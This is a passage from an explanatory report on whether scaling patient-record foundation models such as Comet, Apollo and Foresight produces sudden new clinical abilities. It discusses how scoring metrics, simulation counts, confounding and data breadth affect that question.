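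Skipping pretraining thus gained only 0.008. The extra term gained 0.019, and, as the researchers suggest, a developer could also use it on a pretrained model. They do not name the hospital database or say how many patients it covered, so these small differences are hard to judge. They acknowledge that they did not try very large models and that pretraining may keep its advantage when labels are scarce or the task is open-ended. Comet's mixed results against models trained on labelled patients don't settle the question at larger scale either.

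The theorem is more useful than the experiment for the question of emergence because it sets a limit on how accurate any prediction can be, regardless of the model's size. If living alone affects readmission but the codes in a record contain nothing about whether a patient lives alone, a larger model can't recover that part of the risk except through clues elsewhere in the record. Increasing a model's size can help while its accuracy is far below the limit, but once it gets close, only new kinds of data will help.

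The argument also concerns outcomes already chosen and labelled, and training on those is very unlikely to produce an ability that is emergent in the loose sense. The ECG results are consistent with this, since models trained without labels were better prepared for an unplanned task.

### Deeper records or more people

Developers looking for new kinds of data can seek more detail about each patient or cover more people, and the largest projects have made opposite choices. Apollo, described by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, takes the first approach. It learns from 25 billion records of 7.2 million patients, collected over more than three decades in one large US hospital system. The records cover 28 kinds of data, including images and clinical text, and more than 100,000 distinct medical events. Foresight,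 a project to model the health of England's population, takes the second approach. Its data cover more than 10 billion events for about 57 million people, from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

| Data | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 57 million | about 175 events |
| Comet | 118 million | about 975 events |
| Apollo | 7.2 million | about 3,500 records |

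Apollo has about 20 times as much data per patient as Foresight, and 2.5 times as much in total from an eighth as many people. The comparison is approximate because the units are not identical.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested Apollo on 322 tasks, using 1.4 million held-out patients. The tasks include 95 on the risk of new disease up to five years ahead, 78 on disease progression, 59 on response to treatment and 17 on harm from treatment. In another 61, the model finds similar items or patients, for instance from a text or an image. This breadth does more to answer the complaint that health records are narrow and coded than any number of additional billing codes would. It also raises the limit on how accurate predictions could be in theory, since a tissue slide may contain information about a cancer that its diagnosis code does not.

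Showing emergence would require comparing smaller and larger versions of Apollo on the same tasks, so the breadth of its tasks is not enough to establish it. Rich records can also mislead a model. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026), written for pathologists, calls Apollo one of the largest attempts of its kind but notes that AI systems in pathology have sometimes relied on accidental correlations instead of real biological signals. Using 28 kinds of data gives a model more such correlations to find, including traces of doctors' suspicions like those that may have helped Comet with differential diagnosis.

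Foresight could have shown how far breadth makes up for shallow records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure computing environment, on hospital admissions, vaccinations and other coded data. According to slides by Ellershaw (2025, *Foresight*), it has 243 million parameters and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, and training took four days on eight graphics processors. The slides give about 8 billion events of data, fewer than NHS England's figure. By either count, one pass through the data would give at most about 40 events per parameter, far fewer than the 1,000 tokens that Waxler and colleagues recommend. The team planned to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases and compare the results with those of a simple statistical model. NHS England calls the data "broad but shallow" and says the team hopes to add clinicians' notes,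 blood tests and scans.

Outsiders cannot check how well Foresight works, because a dispute over consent stopped the project. Part of the data came from family doctors, who had supplied it for Covid-19 research. RCGP, their professional body, objected to its use in training an AI model. In May 2025, a joint committee of RCGP and the British Medical Association asked NHS England to halt the work and refer itself to the data protection regulator. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

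The pause has lasted well over a year. medConfidential, a privacy campaign group that strongly opposes the project, reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that Foresight was still paused after its researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to the passage medConfidential quotes from the preprint, the researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and computed scores, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment when their access stopped. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval.

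NHS England (2026) announced in February that the same family-doctor data may also go to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent. A model trained under that rule would learn only from those participants, far fewer than the 57 million patients whose data Foresight used.

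## How clinical measures could create or hide a jump

How suddenly a larger model seems to gain a medical ability depends partly on how researchers score it, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for language models. Most published scores for patient-record models are AUROCs, which tend to rise gradually. AUROC averages all-or-nothing scores over pairs of patients, giving credit when the model ranks the one who fell ill higher. A test with 500 ill patients and 4,500 others has 2.25 million such pairs, and models start ranking different pairs correctly at different sizes. Calibration error also tends to change gradually, because it averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates.

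Doctors often need something stricter, such as the exact diagnosis or a complete treatment plan. In one of Comet's tests, Waxler and colleagues had the models simulate single visits and gave credit only for codes that exactly matched the real record. A full drug code has three tokens, so a model that got each token right 70% of the time, independently, would produce the whole code 34% of the time, rising to 73% at 90% per token. That effect is too mild to produce a jump, and scores on this test improved steadily as the models grew. The effect would be different for a treatment plan with ten independent decisions, which would be entirely right 3% of the time at 70% per decision and 35% of the time at 90%.

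Cut-offs can have the same effect. In the tests of differential diagnosis, Waxler and colleagues flagged a patient if Comet gave a risk of at least 10%. If a larger model raised the estimate of a patient's risk of liver cancer from 8% to 12%, the patient would be newly flagged, though their rank among other patients might hardly change. Comet's way of estimating risk makes this change less abrupt. With 40 simulated timelines per prediction, a flag requires the diagnosis in at least four of them. By chance, this would happen in about 40% of cases at an underlying risk of 8%, and in about 72% at 12%.

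### Risks too small for simulation to measure

With 20 simulated timelines, a model can report risks only in steps of 5%, so it often reports zero risk for patients whose true risk is small. The table shows how often at least one simulation contains the outcome.

| Underlying risk | 20 simulations | 60 simulations | 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 63% |
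| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Estimating risk from a small number of simulated patient futures can create a jump. Suppose that three models of increasing size give the patients who later develop a rare cancer risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and that a patient gets a warning if the cancer appears in at least one simulation. The risk rises tenfold at each step, but with 20 simulations per patient, the share of these patients who get a warning goes from 2% to 18% to 88%, so the ability seems to appear in the largest model. With 100 simulations, most of them already get a warning from the middle model.

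Too few simulations can also hide progress. A model that gives a risk of 1% to every patient who later falls ill and 0.1% to everyone else ranks patients perfectly, so its AUROC should be 1. If each patient's risk were estimated from 20 simulations, the AUROC would be about 0.58, because most patients in both groups would have an estimated risk of zero. With 100 simulations, it would be about 0.78.

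Waxler and colleagues varied the number of simulations for Comet-L on three groups of tasks: predicting complications in patients treated for hyperlipidaemia, new disease in the general population, and the contents of emergency visits. Scores rose with more simulations in all three groups and began to level off, to varying degrees, at about 64. Predictions of new disease depended most on the number of simulations, possibly because most patients have a low risk of any one disease. The researchers had used 60 simulations for those predictions. They suggest that this may be too few and may explain why Comet-L had a lower AUROC than the task-specific models for five of the six diseases. They used only 20 simulations per patient to plot their S-shaped curves of score against loss, which could have flattened the lower part of the curve for rarer outcomes.

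Gao and colleagues, who developed RAVEN, found a similar plateau. They varied the number of simulations from 4 to 256 for three models that predict one token at a time, and performance levelled off near 64. RAVEN, which gives a risk score in a single step, still did better on every disease. The gap was largest for pancreatic cancer, which occurred within two years after only 143 of 283,814 prediction points. The simulating models had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while RAVEN reached 0.69. A tester who saw only the simulated scores might have concluded that the records contained no warning of the disease. Coarse estimates can't fully explain the gap, though, because it remained at 256 simulations.

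For some outcomes, even 100 simulations are too few. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, tested 11 hospital outcomes and found that AUROC was still rising at 100 simulations for rare laboratory abnormalities, such as severely high blood sodium. Adding simulations takes a lot of computing time, and they used more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time to generate the timelines for reproducing one earlier study.

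Their alternative uses information that counting throws away. At every step of a simulation, the model computes the probability that the next token is the outcome, whether or not it then draws that token. One of their methods, SCOPE, adds up these probabilities until the outcome occurs or the time window ends. The other, REACH, prevents the simulation from drawing the outcome and combines the probabilities p₁ to p_T that it would otherwise have had:

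risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

If a simulated timeline has three steps with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, SCOPE gives 1.0% and REACH gives 0.997%. Counting would almost always record a zero. SCOPE and REACH both give the right answer on average, and Solo and colleagues proved that REACH is never noisier than counting. In records from two health systems, they matched the accuracy of 100 simulations while typically generating 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer tokens, and over 80 times fewer for the rarest outcomes. But both methods need the outcome to be a single token. Comet spreads a diagnosis over as many as three tokens and defines a disease by a list of codes, so its developers would have to add a special token for each outcome before using either method.

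### How a small gain can make a tool useful

A hospital that buys a model wants to know whether acting on its predictions does more good than harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, start from the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at 10% accepts nine needless interventions for each patient who needs one, and so treats a missed case as nine times worse than a needless intervention. Net benefit applies that exchange rate to a model's results:

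net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, n is the number of patients, TP is the number the model correctly flags, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. Net benefit is measured in correct flags per patient, after subtracting the harm of wrong flags. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero.

Suppose a hospital tests three sizes of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. The threshold is 10%, and each model flags 100 patients.

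| Model | Correct alerts | False alerts | Patients classified correctly | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 92 | 86.6% | −2.2 |
| Medium | 10 | 90 | 87.0% | 0 |
| Large | 12 | 88 | 87.4% | +2.2 |

Accuracy rises by less than one percentage point from the smallest model to the largest, but the smallest model does harm and the largest helps. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit is above zero exactly when the event rate among flagged patients is higher than the threshold. In this example, that happens when more than 10 of the 100 alerts are correct. Net benefit rises in equal steps, but the hospital's decision changes suddenly from leaving the alerts off to switching them on.

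The model size at which this happens depends on the consequences of an alert. If an alert only prompts a nurse to take another look, the hospital might accept 19 false alerts for each correct one, and even the small model's 100 alerts would be worthwhile. If an alert leads to treatment with a risky drug, the hospital might accept only four false alerts for each correct one, and even the large model would do more harm than good.

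RAVEN's results show that the net benefit of alerts can vary between diseases. For each disease, Gao and colleagues picked out the 1% of prediction points with the highest five-year risk. The disease followed 35% of these points for heart failure and 0.86% for pancreatic cancer. The pancreatic cancer rate is almost six times the average, but it means only about one alert in 116 would be correct. At a threshold of 10%, alerts at these points would have a positive net benefit for heart failure and a negative one for pancreatic cancer.

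Net benefit can also jump without any gain in a model's ability to rank patients by risk. In the sepsis example, the small model gave each flagged patient a risk of at least 10%, but only 8% of them developed sepsis, so its estimates were too high. A hospital can correct this by fitting a simple adjustment to its own patients' outcomes. RAVEN's original risk estimates were so badly calibrated that their Brier score was worse than that of giving everyone the average rate. After Gao and colleagues fitted a similar adjustment, the predictions beat the average rate at both time horizons, while the AUROC did not change. A developer who compares an unadjusted small model with an adjusted large one could mistake the effect of the adjustment for a new ability.

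An apparent jump can also occur when models are well calibrated. Suppose the highest risks predicted by three well-calibrated models, ordered from smallest to largest, are 4%, 8% and 16%. At a threshold of 10%, the first two flag nobody, so their net benefit is zero. The third flags some patients and has a positive net benefit. Plotted against model size, net benefit would stay flat and then rise, much like an emergent ability, even though each model separated patients better than the one before.

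A jump in F1, the score that *ClinEnv* uses, is poor evidence that a model has become either more accurate about risk or more useful. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score, and by whether the measure is either purely statistical or takes proper account of the costs of wrong decisions. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests.

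### Repeated diagnoses inflate scores

Because a model can score well by repeating old diagnoses, Gao and colleagues gave repeated events less weight in RAVEN's training. An event that already appears c times in a patient's record gets a weight of λ^c, down to a set minimum, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a diagnosis already recorded twice counts a quarter as much as a new one. If λ is 1, all events count equally.

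They then measured how often the model predicted a disease on time, meaning no later than its first appearance in the record. For heart attacks, this share nearly doubled as λ decreased from 1 to 0.25. But PR-AUC over all events, including repeated ones, tended to fall. A developer who relied on PR-AUC would have chosen the model that gave less early warning.

To test forecasts of new disease, Gao and colleagues excluded patients whose recent history included the disease. They also excluded cases that began within a year of the prediction, because doctors might already have been investigating them. On this stricter test, the reweighting made less difference. Average AUROC two years ahead was 0.772 with λ at 1 and 0.780 with λ at 0.5. For pancreatic cancer five years ahead, strong reweighting lowered AUROC by 0.046, perhaps because the disease is so rare that the model needs all the available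 examples.

Baherwani et al. and Howe both found that small language models learn to copy repeated sequences quite suddenly. If a patient-record model did the same, a score that included repeated diagnoses could jump at that point, although the model would be no better at predicting a patient's first heart attack. This is an inference from language models, and nobody has yet shown it in patient records.

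### How current models do on clinically relevant tasks

Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) describe the FoMoH benchmark, the broadest test of whether these models are useful, in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. They compared six patient-record models on 14 tasks, using records from Columbia University's medical centre and MIMIC-IV. For each disease, they included only patients already at risk, since a doctor would rarely need a prediction for anyone else. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its output, using 100 to 100,000 labelled patients.

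With few labelled patients, the best foundation model usually ranked patients better than the best model trained for the task alone. The advantage shrank as labels became plentiful. It was small for stroke and for a type of leukaemia, which each affected fewer than 1% of the patients. Training the whole model further on labelled patients, instead of only the classifier, did not reliably help, and it made stroke predictions worse in MIMIC-IV.

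Models that were good at ranking patients by risk were not always well calibrated. At Columbia, the model MOTOR had the best average rank for discrimination, 1.79 among seven competitors, but its average rank for calibration was 4.71. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and Jeanselme and colleagues note that the differences in calibration were small when labels were plentiful. When labels were scarce, the best task-specific models were more consistently ahead on calibration. Hospitals with few labelled patients have the most to gain from a foundation model's ability to rank patients, but they may have to correct the model's predicted risks before using them for decisions.

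A model trained on Stanford's records did consistently worse at Columbia than both task-specific models and a model of the same design trained on Columbia's records. Columbia's patients had about four times as many distinct recorded events per year as Stanford's, so differences in record-keeping may explain part of the gap. An ability that appears at a certain model size in one hospital may be missing at the same model size in another.

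The benchmark provides little evidence about the effects of scale, because the largest model had only about 120 million parameters. Jeanselme and colleagues also did not measure whether the predictions would change doctors' decisions. They used past records and say that clinical trials are still necessary.

### A test that could identify a real jump

A better test than Comet's would use model sizes that are closer together, such as 10 million, 30 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. It would also use several seeds at each size, because some runs can succeed while others of the same size fail. If each run has an even chance of gaining an ability, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time, and ten runs will do so about once in 500 times.

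Much of this would take relatively little compute. Training Comet-S and Comet-M ten times each would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of what Comet-L took. Under Comet's scaling law, a model with 300 million parameters would take about a tenth of Comet-L's compute. Gao and colleagues trained eight sizes of RAVEN on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of their data and found that the best size grew with the amount of data. Repeating the series with different amounts of data would therefore help to distinguish a limit on model size from a shortage of patients.

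The researchers would choose the tasks before training and include some that the smallest models can't do. Acute pancreatitis, which Comet-S could barely predict, is a candidate. Tests of new disease would count first diagnoses only. The researchers would also publish a forecast for the largest model, with a range, before training it. They could base the forecast on proxy tasks, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes as simpler tests whose early results correlate with later ability on harder ones. For example, predicting abnormal kidney tests might serve as a proxy for predicting dialysis. Even if every forecast were sound, about four of the 78 task scores would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance.

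Each task would need AUROC, calibration, the Brier score, and net benefit at a threshold that doctors had agreed on in advance. All the models would run the same number of simulations, and a method such as REACH would show whether any jump came from counting the simulations.

The test would also need many patients with each outcome. If an AUROC of about 0.75 rests on 20 patients with the disease, its 95% range extends roughly 0.12 in either direction, compared with about 0.025 for 500 such patients. Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN on coeliac disease in Stanford's records, with 21 cases, and got an AUROC of 0.672 with a range of 0.52 to 0.78, from almost useless to fairly good. Small samples make net benefit just as imprecise. In the sepsis example, the number of correct alerts out of 100 would vary by about three from one group of patients to another, so a test on 1,000 patients could not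 reliably tell the small model from the large one.

Finally, the researchers would fine-tune the small models on labelled cases, as Snell and colleagues did with language models, to find out whether they were already close to acquiring the ability. In that study, a few hundred examples were often enough to raise models above chance. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also train a model of the same design from scratch on the same cases, because the labels alone might explain any success. Labels would be hard to find for rare diseases. At the rate in Gao and colleagues' two-year test, 300 cases of pancreatic cancer would require about 600,000 prediction points.

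If the fine-tuned small models succeeded and the continuous scores rose steadily, a jump in net benefit would mean that scale had made an existing ability useful. If the small models failed even after fine-tuning, and nearly every run above a certain size succeeded despite a forecast of failure, the ability would meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence.

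## What people want from a large health model and what scale could supply

A test of this kind needs a list of abilities to look for. In *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, a Stanford review, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) listed six benefits that people expect from these models. They then checked which of those benefits developers had tested in 50 models trained on text and 34 trained on patient records.

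| Hoped-for benefit | Evidence for text models | Evidence for patient-record models |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate predictions | Almost all models | Almost all models |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | Scant | A significant number of models |
| Simpler and cheaper deployment | Scant | Scant |
| "Emergent" abilities that open up new uses | Scant | Scant |
| Handling several kinds of data together | Scant | Scant |
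| New ways for people to work with the model, such as prompting | Scant | Scant |

Much like Wei and colleagues, Wornow and colleagues describe emergence as problems becoming solvable once a model is large enough. Their examples are language models that write coherent insurance appeals and patient-record models whose summaries help predict the timing of hundreds of outcomes at once. They don't compare small and large models for either. Their review covers work only up to March 2023, and researchers have since tested some of the other benefits, especially the reduced need for labeled data.

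*Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single model that would read scans, records, laboratory results and genetic data, take on a new task when a doctor described it in plain English, and explain its answers. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

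Companies have since funded projects with similar aims. Ortet (2026) launched in September with a $500 million commitment from Thoreau, a health technology platform. It plans one model, built around the individual patient, for biology, clinical care, hospital operations and finance. Mayo Clinic and Microsoft announced in June 2026 that they were developing a model for "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning", to support earlier diagnoses and more personalised treatment. Neither announcement includes a model size or a test result.

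Ortet intends to train its model from scratch on medical data, and experts disagree about whether this makes sense. Yicai's *一家连demo都没有的医疗大模型公司，凭什么拿到5亿美金？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks why a company without even a demo got $500 million, quotes two founders of medical AI companies. Zhang Chao thinks training from scratch is worthwhile only if the developer has plenty of good private data, the task is very different from ordinary language tasks, and the gains cover the cost. Chen Gang expects general models to learn specialist skills anyway.

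Delphi-2M is a small model, trained on health data, that works well without a general model underneath. The article cites it as evidence that fine-tuning a general model is enough and describes it as a fine-tuned GPT-2, but its developers borrowed only GPT-2's design. Delphi-2M has about 2.2 million parameters, while even the smallest GPT-2 has more than 100 million.

### Learning a rare disease from a few cases

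Moor and colleagues imagine a doctor giving a model the histories of ten patients infected with Langya henipavirus, a newly discovered virus, and asking whether the next patient has it. The model would answer without any change to its parameters, as GPT-3 did when it learned from solved examples in its input.

Current health models need more examples than this. Stanford HAI's *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (2022) cites reports that medical foundation models cut the labelled data needed for a new task tenfold. In the FoMoH benchmark, medical foundation models had an advantage with as few as 100 labelled patients. But in both cases researchers trained a classifier or the model itself on the examples instead of showing them in the input. When Hegselmann and colleagues put solved examples in a general language model's input, adding two helped slightly and adding more did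 not.

Comet's design rules out Moor and colleagues' scenario, however many parameters it has. Its input is one patient's history, so its training includes no comparisons between patients. Ten average records would also take about 12,800 tokens, more than its limit of 8,192. A model trained on groups of patients who share a disease might suddenly gain the ability to learn from examples. Small language models abruptly learn to find and copy earlier patterns in their input during training, but nobody knows whether comparing patients depends on the same mechanism.

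Ten cases contain little information, and a larger model can't change that. If eight of the ten had a cough, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If none had kidney failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The rest of the prediction would have to come from what the model learned about similar viruses in training, and that knowledge probably grows gradually with scale, as recall of obscure facts did in Li's experiment.

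Evidence from an existing model is discouraging. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, a patient-record model trained on MIMIC-IV. It generated common codes about as often as they occur in the training data, but rare codes less often than they occur there. The paper didn't test whether a larger model would do better.

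### Answering questions nobody trained the model for

Comet already does a limited version of this. Waxler and colleagues point out that a single set of simulated timelines can answer many questions, such as whether an event will happen, how often, and in what order events are likely to occur. A doctor could ask how likely a patient is to be admitted before the next diabetes check, and a program could count the timelines in which that happens. This works even with the smallest Comet, and the answers should improve gradually with size. But the question has to be about events in Comet's vocabulary, so its timelines can't show why a patient missed an appointment, however large the model becomes.

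Moor and colleagues want a model that can answer questions asked in ordinary language, such as how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound image. They cite CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays paired with their written reports and can detect dozens of diseases without training on labels for them. This ability is emergent in the loose sense, since the reports already named the diseases.

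Questions that need several steps are more likely to produce a jump. In another of their examples, a surgeon asks about an object on the screen during an examination of the small intestine. The model has to recognise a large blood vessel, locate it, and conclude from the neighbouring organs that the patient may have an abnormal connection between the aorta and the intestine. The answer is right only if all three steps are right, so scoring each step separately would give earlier warning of a jump, as it would with long sums.

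An insurance appeal is similar. The writer must find the relevant facts in the record, find the insurer's rule and connect the two, and the insurer then approves or denies the appeal. The quality of the letters might improve gradually with model size while the share of successful appeals rose steeply. Researchers could test this at low cost by having several sizes of one language model write the same 200 appeals, then asking reviewers to score the facts, the rule and the argument separately as well as decide each case.

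### Early differential diagnosis

Earlier diagnosis is one of Mayo Clinic's stated aims, and Comet provides the most detailed evidence on it. Waxler and colleagues chose nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and gallbladder and nine rheumatic diseases, which affect joints and connective tissue. At each of several dates in the year before a patient's diagnosis, Comet estimated the patient's risk of all nine diseases in the group over the following 18 months. The last date was the start of the visit at which the patient was diagnosed.

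For most of the diseases, Comet-L gave more than half of the patients a risk of at least 10% for the correct disease by that last date. For most, it had also flagged more than a quarter of the patients weeks earlier. It flagged cancers, chronic viral hepatitis and alcoholic liver disease much earlier than acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly and may leave no trace in the record beforehand.

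For all nine sets of patients in the liver, pancreas and gallbladder group, the disease Comet-L flagged most often was the correct one. It did less well on rheumatic diseases, where it flagged osteoarthritis in most patients whatever they turned out to have. For patients with the other eight rheumatic diseases, the correct disease ranked second in five sets, third in two and fourth in one. Waxler and colleagues suggest that doctors often record osteoarthritis first when a patient has unexplained joint pain. If so, the model's predictions reflect this recording habit as well as the disease itself.

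The same problem affects the early warnings. Suppose a doctor suspects pancreatic cancer and orders a scan and a blood test for a tumour marker. Many patients with those orders turn out to have the disease, so a model that has learned this will predict a higher risk. The warning is correct, but the doctor has already acted. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish such a warning from one that comes before anyone suspects the disease.

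A larger model may be better both at spotting early signs of disease and at recognizing that a clinician already suspects it, so rising scores don't show how much time patients would gain. Researchers could find out by recording the date of the first test or referral that suggests suspicion and counting only the warnings that came before it. They could also delete such orders from the records and see how far the scores fall. Gao and colleagues excluded cases that began within a year of the prediction, which is a cruder version of the same idea.

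Comet's test also included only patients who went on to receive one of the diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many healthy people the model would wrongly flag. In Gao and colleagues' two-year test, pancreatic cancer followed about 50 of every 100,000 predictions. A model that flagged half of those cases and 1% of the rest would produce about 25 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones. Accuracy at this task should improve smoothly with scale, but a model might become useful quite suddenly once there were few enough false warnings for a clinic to follow up.

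### Moving a model between hospitals

Hospitals want a model that works without expensive local training. Stanford HAI estimates that preparing the data for one custom model can cost more than $200,000. It also notes that Epic began retraining its sepsis model on each hospital's data after critics found it performed poorly.

Tools that read text, like models of coded records, often transfer poorly to data from new sources. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes programs that remove patients' names and other identifying details from clinical notes. One program it cites was trained on one collection of notes and found only 39% of the names in nurses' notes from another source, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97%.

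Adding parameters doesn't enable a model to interpret another hospital's codes if they were absent from its training data. Wornow and colleagues cite DescEmb, a design that replaces each code with its description in words so that the model no longer depends on one coding system. The language model that Hegselmann and colleagues tested on British records gained part of its advantage in the same way. Switching to such a design could sharply improve performance at a new hospital without a larger model.

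Training on data from many hospitals is the other obvious remedy, and it should bring gradual gains. Comet's data come from 310 health systems, far more than the one or two that supplied data for most models in the Stanford review. But all 310 use Epic's software, and Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on a random tenth of patients from the same database. A better test would exclude one entire health system from training, then more, and measure how performance on the excluded systems changed.

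Moor and colleagues expect large models to adapt to new data without retraining. For instance, a hospital could show a model a few images from a new scanner. This adaptation would use the same ability as learning a rare disease from ten cases, and it might appear just as abruptly. Moor and colleagues think it would require extremely diverse training data, because researchers have mostly seen this kind of adaptation in large language models.

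### Predicting the effect of a treatment

A model that predicts what will happen to a patient may not be able to predict what would happen under a different treatment. Wornow and colleagues suggest that a doctor might one day give a patient-record model a desired result, such as normal long-term blood sugar, and ask which drugs would achieve it. But the drugs that most often precede normal blood sugar in the records may simply be the ones doctors give to people with mild diabetes.

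Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients with an infection, half of them severely ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe patients and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. They judge severity at the bedside and don't enter it in the record.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
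|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All | 900 | 244 (27%) | 1,100 | 125 (11%) |

The drug helps everyone, but treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the drug and who dies. A model trained on these records has only the last row to learn from. The risk it learns for treated patients is

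p(death | treated) = 0.30 × 0.89 + 0.04 × 0.11 ≈ 27%

where 0.89 and 0.11 are the shares of severe and mild patients among those treated. The risk that a doctor needs is

p(death | do(treat)) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 17%

The notation do(treat) means that every patient gets the drug, however sick they are. If nobody got it, 22.5% would die. The drug therefore prevents 5.5 deaths per 100 patients, although the records seem to show that it causes about 16.

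Training on more patients doesn't fix this. A small model might give vague predictions for both groups, but a larger one with more data would come closer to 27% and 11%. Those figures accurately predict what happens to patients whom doctors chose to treat or not to treat, but they are a very poor basis for deciding whether to give the drug. *DoubleGen* (2025) makes the same point about models trained only on treated patients, whose predictions are too pessimistic when those patients were sicker to begin with.

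Richer records help more. Suppose the record also contains a blood test that is positive in 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Among patients with a positive test, 29.6% of the treated and 28.3% of the untreated die. Among those with a negative test, the figures are 16.2% and 5.8%. Averaged over the two halves, the drug now seems to add about 6 deaths per 100 patients instead of 16. This is a large improvement, but the model would still recommend against a drug that works.

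A large patient-record model may be able to infer how ill a patient is from many clues in the record. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn such patterns. They trained a 146-million-parameter model on about 340,000 patients of a Tokyo hospital, then changed single values in the records of people admitted with Covid-19. When they raised a marker of inflammation by 50 to 200 milligrams per litre, the simulated patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir and died more often. When they made kidney function worse, remdesivir prescriptions fell and deaths rose, as expected from the medical guidance of the time.

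These results show that the model had learned how doctors prescribe as well as how patients fare, but they don't show what remdesivir does. Simulated patients who received the drug would again tend to be sicker than those who did not, so comparing the two groups would not isolate its effect. Akagi and colleagues say they did not simulate different treatment choices because doing so requires causal modelling and there is no widely accepted way to evaluate the results.

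A randomised trial removes the problem by assigning the drug at random, so that both groups have about the same share of severe patients. With the figures in the example, a trial of about 1,640 people, split equally between the two groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. An analysis of millions of patients' records may still give the wrong answer.

Trials are often too slow, too expensive or unethical, and researchers can then estimate a drug's effect from records by adding assumptions. They must assume that the records contain every important factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and that patients of each kind sometimes get the drug and sometimes don't. If doctors had recorded severity, researchers could compare treated and untreated patients separately among severe and mild cases, then average across the two groups to recover 17% and 22.5%. *DoubleGen* builds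 such a correction into the training of generative models. It uses a doubly robust method, which combines a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcomes and can tolerate errors in one of them. No correction of this kind can adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, and researchers can't prove from the records that nothing is missing.

A language model might still give the right answer about a drug because its training text included the trial results. That knowledge could well improve with scale, but it would come from the trials, and the model would have little basis for an answer about a drug that nobody had tested.

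### Finding new disease patterns

The Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard, run by a co-author of the generalist proposal, says it builds models that "find what no one asked them to look for". This wish is the closest to emergence in the strict sense, because nobody can write a test for an unknown pattern. It is also the hardest to forecast. For example, Van Adrichem and colleagues' method of extrapolating from hints works only if the correct solutions to the problems are known.

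Existing models offer a few encouraging signs. The recurring symbols that Apple's researchers found in models of wearable-sensor data match conditions that doctors already know, and C2S-Scale's prediction about silmitasertib held up in human cells. But a disease without a name has no code in patient records. A model trained on those records could at most represent patients with the disease as similar to one another internally, and a researcher would have to notice the group and work out what the patients had in common.

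A large model can also produce far more patterns than anyone can check. A set of 1,000 diseases has 499,500 possible pairs. If none of them were truly related and a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5% significance level, about 25,000 would look related by chance. Researchers can use a stricter cutoff, and should then look for the remaining patterns in another group of patients. Even a pattern that appears there too may reflect how doctors test and bill.

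Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, contrast biology with mathematics, where AI systems can produce new results without collecting data. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in preventing and treating disease to need new observations as well as better models. On behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, they announced more than $125 million in grants for public datasets. Larger models may well get better at proposing hypotheses, perhaps abruptly, but researchers will still have to test each one in a laboratory or in patients.

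### Recalling and identifying patients

Scale might bring some abilities that nobody wants. A model could repeat private facts from its training records, or help someone work out which patient an anonymous record belongs to. Removing names is only a partial defence. The program that missed 61% of the names in another source's notes would have left those names in any training text it prepared. According to the title of *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), language models with prompts written for a particular institution can find identifying details that both the removal programs and the human-made answer keys missed.

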